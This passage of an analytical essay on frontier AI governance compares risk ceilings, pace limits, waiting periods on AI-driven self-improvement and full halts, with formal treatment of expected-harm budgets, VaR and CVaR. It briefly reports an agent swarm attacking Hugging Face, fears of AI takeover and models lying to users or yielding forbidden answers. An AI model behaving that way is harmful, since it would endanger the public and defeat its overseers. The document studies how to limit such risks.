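Slowing down also reduces risk, so the lab could apply the rule to its pace. With a factor of 10, it would treat a harm of 100 as if it were 1,000 and make 0.25 releases a year. The ceiling would then hardly matter. Similarly, in British industry, HSE found that its ceilings on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. A British firm has a legal duty to keep reducing risk below the ceiling, while a lab that goes "as fast as possible, subject to safety limits" takes risk up to it.

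The rule does not stop firms from using safety gains to go faster. HSE accepts looser controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is smaller than it had thought, provided the remaining risk is still as low as reasonably practicable. The ceiling eventually stops this. When research halved the risk and weighing led the imaginary lab to accept a 2.5% risk, a 1% ceiling would have held it to 3.16 releases. The ceiling also limits the damage if a lab gives risk too little weight.

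Someone still has to set the price of the risk and the factor that multiplies it. The UK's Health and Safety Executive tells firms to check whether their conclusion holds when they vary their assumptions, and it does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument. Firms have to make their case to inspectors who don't profit from the result.

Pressure to go faster can still influence the rule itself. In 2025 a review of British nuclear regulation recommended a proportionality test. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* describes it as essentially the test the law firm had proposed to replace gross disproportion. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026 and told Parliament that an independent panel would examine the tolerability framework. It also plans to let the nuclear regulator consider economic growth and national security, according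 to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

Supporters say that excessive caution has made nuclear power stations slow and expensive to build. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) concedes that the present system causes delay and uncertainty, but warns that treating caution as inefficiency could shift the baseline for judging what is proportionate. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports an analysis which found that some of the promised clarifications, including those on how to define risk, were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

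## The cases for limiting the pace itself and for stopping

Labs that cap risk and labs that weigh it against speed both have to estimate how dangerous their models are. A rule about speed itself, such as a minimum wait between steps, doesn't require that estimate. Amodei has proposed such a rule as part of a wider plan to slow AI down.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that two developments had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because labs were using AI systems to build more capable ones, a cycle known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

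His argument depends on how long safety work takes. A lab needs time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators need time to confirm that it has done so. If this takes four months, a lab that trains a new model every six months can finish the work on one before the next arrives. But if AI helps the lab train a model every three months, the lab will still be working on one when the next arrives, and it will fall further behind each time.

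AI could also speed up safety work, and if it did so by the same factor, there would be less need to slow down. Labs hope to use it this way, but Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls their plans "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now observe models going wrong in ways that matter. He believes that if labs had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

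He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

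Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other two need cooperation because, as 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had already said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The employees, who signed the statement in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

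Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubted that such an industry should regulate itself. In November Amodei went some way towards meeting this objection by outlining legislation with five principles:

- Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
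- Government agencies, or testers they license, test and audit frontier models, and the government can block a release, an internal use or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Companies admit embedded evaluators, who check that safety practices work as described.
- A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models would build their successors without any human intervention or understanding.
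- A qualified agency paces the frontier by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The principle about pacing the frontier is closer to a limit on risk than on speed, since a lab with good enough safeguards could go as fast as it liked. Only the speed limit on self-improvement restricts the pace however safe the models are.

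### The waiting period

Labs have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently, so a ban on all self-improvement would prohibit a lot of harmless work. Amodei suggests a waiting period instead. A lab that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially.

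Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this delay as an experiment. If it finishes training a model on 1 March, it can use the model for capabilities research from 15 March. A 90-day law would make it wait until 30 May. Safety researchers can use the new model immediately, and everyone else can keep using the old one.

An inspector needs only the date and a record of what the lab used the model for. Deciding which models count is harder, because a lab that improved its model a little every week might never produce one with "significantly greater" capabilities, even though the small gains added up.

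Lifland estimated what the wait would achieve if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from very wide ranges. In the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run causes a delay of only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

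Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of self-improvement by a year, but expect that this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), two forecasters favour combining a cap with a wait, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect in the long run.

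A lab can also do more safety research without slowing capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. When the lab moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk is lower. Also cutting capabilities research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point, even under the best such rule Gan tested. This counts against the claim that safety requires slower capabilities research, at least under the model's assumptions about how safety knowledge grows. Everyone in this debate would still consider a 51% chance of catastrophe too high.

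### How a cap on pace differs from a cap on risk

Suppose the imaginary lab drops its 1% risk limit and instead agrees to at most two releases a year. Anyone can check whether it complies by counting the releases. The table shows what happens if the 0.2% figure behind its risk estimate is four times too high or four times too low.

| True figure | Yearly risk at two releases | Releases allowed by a 1% risk limit |
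|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 4.47 |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.24 |
| 0.8% | 3.2% | 1.12 |

If the models are safer than expected, the cap on pace prevents more than half the releases the lab could make within a 1% risk limit. If they are more dangerous, the cap allows more than three times the acceptable risk. A risk limit adjusts in both cases, but only if the lab knows the true risk per release. If the lab believes that risk is 0.2% when it is 0.8%, its total risk is 4%, which is worse than under the cap on pace.

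Under a cap on pace, safety gains lower the risk instead of letting the lab release faster. At a fixed two releases a year, halving the danger of each release cuts the yearly risk from 0.8% to 0.4%. But the lab can't speed up by making its models safer, so it loses the incentive that Anthropic hoped for in 2023. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) gives this as the reason that Amodei, who suggested both capability thresholds and a cap on computing power in September, now prefers the thresholds.

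Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, disagrees with that preference. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince auditors with a safety case or halt development. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Because the pressure to continue would be heavy, Westover expects auditors to let companies carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Judging models one at a time also misses some dangers, such as thieves stealing a lab's methods and using them to build a dangerous model that the lab never built.

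Westover would therefore start with a cruder rule, such as forbidding labs to use any model less than six months old for AI research. Slowing down now also shows rivals that a company is serious, whereas a promise to stop later is hard to believe. Westover accepts that it would be ideal to have a competent body continually judge how much research to allow, but doesn't think people could agree on one or write it into law. A cap on pace is a stopgap while risk estimates are poor, and it should become less attractive if they improve.

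### The case for stopping

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can't see the edge. He likens Amodei's September proposal to slowing to about 50 km/h, while his own advice is "You need to stop the car!"

After the November essay, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50. He supposed that Anthropic would no longer be able to stop its model, Claude, after six more generations. A 14-day wait after each would give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 more days. Häggström considers this estimate generous because six generations may be far too many and he assumed that a lab makes no progress while it waits.

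The same calculation for a 90-day wait gives 540 days, or about a year and a half. Häggström acknowledges the longer proposal, but objects that Amodei won't adopt it without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, draft a treaty that sets out what stopping would involve. They start from the view that AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Developers still can't stop their models from lying to users or giving forbidden answers to cleverly worded requests, which are much easier problems, and a failure with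 superintelligence could be permanent. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. The MIRI group argues that even this is unacceptable, since societies take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, which could last for decades. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The limit would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but people could keep using existing AI. Better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous, so the agreement would also restrict some research. Anyone who owned more than 16 top-end AI chips (worth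 about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, and that the ban they propose would give up benefits, hurt industry, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

Supporters of a halt think that no pace above zero meets an acceptable risk limit. The running example can't represent this view, because its risk shrinks towards zero as releases become rarer, so some slow pace always satisfies the limit. Häggström instead compares the danger to the edge of a canyon, which is in the same place however fast the car goes.

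Suppose instead that building superintelligence with today's methods carries a 10% risk of extinction at any speed, and that the limit is 1%. Then the only acceptable pace is zero until safety work has cut the risk tenfold. If that work halves the risk every year, the halt needs to last about 3.3 years. If it removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the halt needs to last about 22 years. Amodei's extra year or two would leave a risk of 2.5% to 5% in the faster case and 8% to 9% in the slower one.

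### Amodei's reply and the critics' answer

Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that labs can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they can't. He therefore accepts that a lab should stop if it can't build AI safely, but disagrees with Häggström about whether labs can currently do that.

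Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

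The American lead is much shorter than that. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh reports Amodei's observation that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Even the year or two he hopes to gain could use up the whole lead, unless China slows down too. So his plan also seems to need either the international coordination he lists as his third step or restrictions that hold China back.

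Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This fallback makes a halt less risky if China won't cooperate, though someone would still have to judge when the talks had failed.

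Scher and colleagues agree that one country can't solve the problem by stopping. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that if only the two countries made a deal, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. A lab that stops while its rivals continue can eliminate its own contribution to the risk, but the total risk may still exceed any acceptable limit.

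### The case that slowing down is dangerous

Some writers see this as a reason for careful labs to keep going. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that safety measures such as monitoring and delay are expensive, and that companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. In Decker's view, if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

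*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the essayist Scott Alexander as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment. Alexander has also defended a plan for careful companies to follow if attempts to agree on a pause fail. They would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, use the lead to make it safer, and release it only when a less careful rival was about to overtake them.

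In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that the fallback plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, since under both, people who consider themselves the good guys should accelerate. The plan also relies on speed to create a lead that leaves time for safety work. If two careful companies both follow it, each has to try to get ahead of the other, and that lead may disappear.

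In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests a less risky way to test whether rivals would follow a pause. One lab would publicly stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else paused. The lab could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It would risk only the ground it lost to rivals during the trial.

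The United States may also have more room to slow down than its short lead suggests. Parrack (2026) calculates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country has about nine times China's AI computing power. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On those figures, the American lab could give up its lead and still match the Chinese lab's research speed with about 29% of its computing power, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers. This depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips.

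Slowing American labs might slow Chinese ones too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

Other opponents of a pause worry about never getting the benefits. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart. In wolajacy's view, a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period of little funding, and never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also considers it a blunder to halt and later resume in a worse position, but is more sympathetic to pacing, which lets development speed up again when security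 and resilience improve.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand. She thinks people would be unlikely to forget about a technology they knew was so valuable, and that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

Bostrom's figures of 40 years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it allow a rough estimate of how high the risk of a permanent stop could be before a pause was no longer worthwhile. If a pause cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of never resuming was below about 16%, ignoring deaths during the pause. Wolajacy's evidence that investors scare easily suggests that a restart could be slow, but it is weaker evidence that nobody would ever try again.

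## Whether "without causing harm" can be written as a limit

A lab that neither stops nor fixes its pace in advance has to turn "without causing harm" into a condition that a plan either meets or fails. It could rule out any possibility of harm, or it could cap the expected harm, the probability of harm, or the average harm in the worst cases. These conditions allow very different speeds, and the speed also depends on whether the lab applies the condition to each release or to all its releases together.

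### Ruling out every possible harm

Taken literally, the phrase means:

P(harm) = 0

The imaginary lab's yearly risk is 0.2% times v squared, which is zero only if v is zero, so a limit of zero risk would stop the lab from releasing anything. It would also rule out most other activities, because nearly everything that could happen has a probability above zero, as the philosopher Michael Huemer points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010). Someone who must never risk breaking a promise can't do anything, because any action might break a promise they have forgotten making.

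Even doing nothing may not satisfy the limit. In the earlier example of stolen models, the lab faced a 1.2% risk even with no releases. A lab that stops might also let a less careful rival take the lead, or delay a treatment that would have saved lives. If every option carries some chance of harm, the feasible set is empty, and the rule excludes stopping along with everything else.

A rule that forbids only actions certain to cause harm would be too permissive, since hardly any outcome is certain. A rule against intended harm would also allow almost everything a lab does, because the harms people fear from AI are mostly accidents or misuse by criminals.

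### A budget for expected harm

A lab can instead accept some harm on average, up to a budget D:

E[harm] ≤ D

For a series of decisions, this becomes the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) introduced earlier:

maximize E[Σ γ^(t−1) r(s_t, a_t)]

subject to E[Σ γ^(t−1) d(s_t, a_t)] ≤ D

At step t the lab is in situation s_t and takes action a_t, which brings a reward r and a harm d. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less.

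Comparing every possible plan soon becomes impractical. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 59,049 plans, even if the lab always responds to the same situation in the same way. The usual method is to choose how often each action occurs in each situation, written ζ(s, a), and work out the plan afterwards. Total reward is then the sum of ζ(s, a) × r(s, a), and total harm is the sum of ζ(s, a) × d(s, a). The frequencies also have to fit together, because the lab can be in a situation only as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else:

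Σₐ ζ(s, a) = p(s) + γ Σ P(s | z, a) × ζ(z, a)

Here p(s) is the chance of starting in situation s, and P(s | z, a) is the chance that action a in situation z leads to s. The last sum runs over every z and a. No line multiplies one unknown by another, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The lab recovers the plan by dividing each ζ(s, a) by the total for situation s, which gives the probability of taking action a there. The online notes *Linear programming formulation* set out this program and refer readers to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for details.

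A small example shows why the best plan may involve chance. Suppose the imaginary lab spends each month either building capabilities or repairing its safeguards. A month of building adds one unit of capability and leaves the safeguards behind the capabilities. It causes 1 unit of expected harm if the safeguards were ready at the start of the month and 4 if they were already behind. A month of repair makes the safeguards ready and causes no harm. The budget is a long-run average of 1 unit of harm a month, with no discounting.

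Let x be the share of months the lab spends building with safeguards ready, y the share building with safeguards behind, and z the share repairing. The lab always builds when its safeguards are ready, so each repair leads to one month of type x:

maximize x + y

subject to x + y + z = 1, x = z, and x + 4y ≤ 1

The solution is x = 3/7, y = 1/7 and z = 3/7, so when its safeguards are behind, the lab should build with probability 1/4 and repair with probability 3/4. It would then build in 57% of months and cause exactly the harm allowed. If it always repaired, it would build in only half of all months and cause half the harm allowed, while if it never repaired, it would cause four times the harm allowed.

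*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, under fairly general conditions, a problem with M constraints has a best plan that needs at most M more actions than a plan with no randomizing. With one budget, a single random choice between two actions is enough. A lab would still struggle to explain to the public that it chose a dangerous month by coin toss. Here it could instead follow a seven-month calendar: build, repair, build, repair, build, build, repair. This gives the same shares of building and repair, but the lab has to keep track of the month as well as the state of its safeguards.

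A more serious objection is that a budget for expected harm doesn't distinguish a likely small loss from an unlikely disaster. A 50% chance of losing 2 units and a 1% chance of losing 100 units both use up one unit of the budget.

### Capping the probability, or the worst cases

A chance constraint, such as the imaginary lab's 1% limit, has the form:

P(severe harm) ≤ α

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper set out this kind of constraint in 1959. It ignores how far a harm exceeds the cut-off for "severe", but a regulator can address this by setting separate limits for different sizes of accident. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the Dutch nuclear industry does so. Its limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N², which is one in 100,000 for ten deaths, one in 10 million for a hundred and one in a billion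 for a thousand. An accident ten times as deadly therefore has to be a hundred times less likely, whereas a limit on expected deaths would only require it to be ten times less likely.

Banks often express a chance constraint as value at risk (VaR), the loss they will not exceed with a stated probability. Saying that a 99% VaR must be at most 50 is the same as saying that the chance of losing more than 50 must be at most 1%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also takes account of how large the losses beyond that point are. At the 99% level it is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases:

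CVaR₉₉ = (1/0.01) × ∫ VaR_u du, for u from 0.99 to 1

A 50% chance of losing 2 has a CVaR of 2, while a 1% chance of losing 100 has a CVaR of 100. A CVaR limit of 50 would allow the first gamble and forbid the second, although both have an expected loss of 1.

CVaR also doesn't reflect some increases in risk. Once the chance of losing 100 reaches 1%, the worst 1% of cases all contain that loss, so CVaR is 100 whether the chance is 1% or 60%. A limit of 100 would never slow the lab down, so the limit has to be lower than the harm it is meant to prevent.

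The table applies each condition to the running example, measuring harm by the number of releases whose benefit it would cancel.

| Condition | Limit | Releases a year if the harm is 100 | Releases a year if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possible harm | Probability of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected harm | At most 1 | 2.24 | 0.71 |
| Probability of severe harm | At most 1% | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Average harm in the worst 1% of cases | At most 80 | 2.00 | 0.63 |

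### How permitted risks add up to a forbidden one

Suppose a lab allows each release a 1% chance of severe harm and makes ten independent releases at 0.9% each. Every release passes, but the chance that at least one of them causes severe harm is:

1 − 0.991¹⁰ ≈ 8.6%

If each release carries a 1% risk of causing harm, the risk that at least one of a hundred releases causes harm is about 60%. In the running example, each release carries a risk of 0.2% times v, the number of releases a year, so a 1% limit on each release would allow five a year. The lab's yearly risk would then be about 5%, even though it could truthfully report that no release had exceeded 1%.

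Moral philosophers met the same problem when they asked how absolute prohibitions apply to risky actions. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) discusses a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong has to decide how sure they must be of the skier's guilt before shooting.

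Suppose the cut-off is a 5% chance of innocence, and two such skiers, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, threaten two separate groups. The rule allows a rescuer to shoot either skier, whatever happens to the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

Huemer extends the argument to any view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. He thinks such a view should respect the principle that "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If A and B are each acceptable whether or not you do the other, it should be acceptable to do both. A cut-off on the risk of each action breaks this principle. OpenAI's position that its safety bars come before speed has the same structure if no gain in speed can justify missing a bar. If the bar is a maximum probability of harm, the company could find each of ten releases acceptable but all ten together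 unacceptable.

The obvious reply is to apply the cut-off to everything the agent does. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. If the limit were 1%, the courts' total risk of punishing an innocent person could not exceed 1%. But even if they convicted only when the chance of innocence was below one in 100,000, a far stricter standard than any real court uses, they would almost certainly have punished someone innocent after a million convictions. He also asks whose actions count. If everyone's do, each jury's standard of proof depends on what all the other juries have done. If only a person's own actions count, a juror who has served before may need stronger proof than a first-time juror on the same jury.

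Limiting the risk to each individual would let the courts carry on, but Huemer shows that such a limit can favor mass killing. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war in several ways but must not expose any innocent person to a risk above 10%. Shooting the enemy leader's brother breaks the limit, because there is a 10.1% chance that he is an innocent civilian. The soldier could instead destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, because each inhabitant would have only a 10% chance of dying. Britain's safety regulator avoids this problem by setting one ceiling for the risk to a person and another for the risk of accidents that kill 50 or more.

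In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney defends cut-offs against the charge that any particular number is arbitrary. He imagines that he has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If keeping a promise matters more than any amount of fun, once the chance that he promised reaches 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some, so he has no good reason to go to the game. This gives a principled cut-off in simple cases, but 50% is far too high for a limit on catastrophe. Tarsney calls his own answer to the adding-up problem "intuitively imperfect".

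Huemer would give up absolute priority. If causing a harm for certain counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of causing it should count with weight p × W. Risks then add up without paradox, but the lab must again weigh speed against risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes this kind of weighing as the orthodox approach, but warns that it may give too much influence to tiny probabilities of enormous harm.

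For a lab, the best reply is to limit the total risk it takes in a year. This fails for courts, because a country has to try a great many cases and can't stop convicting people in October because it has reached the year's limit. A lab makes only a handful of major releases, so it can plan them together and delay one until January. It also doesn't have to treat the limit as an absolute moral rule, since it can set it by weighing benefits against harms.

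Huemer's question about whose actions count still matters. Ten labs that each keep to 1% a year run a combined risk of about 9.6%, if their risks are independent. A single lab that keeps to 1% a year for ten years runs the same risk. A yearly limit also makes the decision in December depend on what the lab did in January, so the lab has to stick to a plan.

### The same result in finance

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. Doubling an investment should double its risk. An investment that never does worse than another should not count as riskier. Adding safe cash should lower the risk by the amount added. The risk of two investments together should be no more than the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity. They call a measure with all four properties "coherent",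 which is a narrower idea than the coherence of a policy.

VaR can fail the last test. Suppose a firm runs two independent projects, each with a 0.9% chance of losing 100. Each has a 99.1% chance of losing nothing, so its 99% VaR is 0. Together they have only a 98.2% chance of losing nothing, so their combined 99% VaR is 100. If the firm set a VaR limit of 0 for each project, both would meet it, but the firm as a whole would far exceed it.

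CVaR here is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. For one project, that 1% is made up of the 0.9% of cases that lose 100 and another 0.1% that lose nothing, so the average is 90. For both projects together, 0.0081% of cases lose 200 and the other 0.9919% lose 100, so the average is about 101. This is less than 180, the sum of the two projects' separate CVaRs.

| | One project | Both projects | One project of double the size |
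|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 99% CVaR | 90 | 101 | 180 |

The last column shows why Heath, one of Artzner's co-authors, said in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk* that VaR can discourage diversification and doesn't let a firm divide a risk limit among its activities. VaR ranks putting everything into one project that might lose 200 as safer than splitting the money between two, while CVaR ranks splitting as safer. CVaR also lets a firm with a total limit of 100 give two teams 50 each, knowing that their combined CVaR can't exceed 100.

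*Subadditivity re–examined* defends VaR by arguing that it is subadditive in most practical applications, so firms do not need a more complicated measure just to get coherence. That may well be true of ordinary investments, whose prices usually move a little and occasionally a lot. Catastrophic harm from AI looks more like the two projects above, where nothing goes wrong in the great majority of cases and the loss is huge in the rest.

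CVaR doesn't completely solve the adding-up problem. Suppose the loss of 100 stands for human extinction, which can happen only once. One release with a 0.9% risk then has a CVaR of 90, and ten such releases together have a CVaR of 100, even though the total risk is 8.6%. Expected harm rises from 0.9 to about 8.6, so it tracks the risk much more closely. A lab that fears one irreversible catastrophe would do better to limit the total probability of that catastrophe across all its releases.

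### What a complete limit has to settle

A limit such as 1% means little until the lab says which harms, people, period and decisions it covers, and what alternative the risk is compared with.

A limit that covers one kind of accident should be stricter than a limit that covers all of them. American rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, the industry later adopted a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit is only slightly looser, because the three old ones added up to 90 in a million.

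Limits also differ in whom they protect. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within a mile of a power station and the risk to the population within 50 miles. An AI company sells its services worldwide, so Koessler and colleagues suggest its limit may have to cover harm anywhere. They also think a lab needs a rule for which harms count as caused by its AI. The lab might count an attack by someone using its model but not the harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

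A limit on harm also needs a time period. Aviation counts risk per flight hour, and the nuclear industry counts it per reactor-year. Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but a terrorist might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help. A limit on harm within a year would not cover that attack, even if the help came on the day the model was released.

Whoever sets the limit also has to specify whether it applies to one model, to everything a lab does or to the whole industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers' safety frameworks usually judge risks one at a time and often include no method for combining them. Risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and breaches of privacy are hard to add up because they have no obvious common unit. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk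 should make the whole model unacceptable.

The choice of comparison may matter most. A lab can count all the harm that might follow a release, or only the harm the release would add, called marginal risk. Suppose a severe cyberattack has a 3% chance of happening this year, and releasing a model that helps defenders would reduce that to 2.5%. A 1% limit on total risk would forbid the release, but a limit on marginal risk would allow it. Using marginal risk also answers the objection that doing nothing is risky, because the lab compares each option with doing nothing.

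The drawback is that the baseline can move. If each new model may add half a percentage point to the risk from models already on the market, ten models in a row can pass and together raise the risk by five points. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They report that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Koessler and colleagues add that a lab that includes its rivals' expected models in the baseline may behave recklessly because it expects them to do the same.

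The lab still has to choose a number, and the limits used in other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

### How current proposals measure up

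Most AI companies set capability thresholds instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", when applied to help with biological weapons, identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 7% for how it set a risk tolerance, because it only implied one through its capability thresholds. Guidance for companies and regulators often doesn't specify a number either. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises them on how to set limits but deliberately doesn't draw any red lines.

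*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) illustrates the form a limit could take with a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stayed at 10% a year for a decade, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 65%.

Koessler and colleagues want companies to define limits on risk, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the thresholds when making decisions. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among assessors, so that one judges how far a model helps with acquiring a biological agent, for example, and another judges how far it helps with releasing it.

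They say that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them, because risk estimates are still unreliable. This is sensible advice, but if a lab can exceed its limit after considering the benefits and what its competitors are doing, it is no longer maximizing speed subject to a constraint. The capability thresholds would have to serve as the constraint instead, and they would keep the risk below the limit only if the lab had set them at the right level.

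The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in some ways. The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company that signs it to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from its most advanced models. The company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It may proceed only if it judges both the individual risks and the model's "overall systemic risk" acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests have missed an ability, the model improves later or someone gets round the safeguards.

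The company still chooses how much risk is acceptable, and it may express its estimate in a word such as "moderate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is critical for companies to set their tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. They can revise their frameworks later, provided they record what changed and why. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is also optional, and that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

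| What a limit must fix | Sample limit in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
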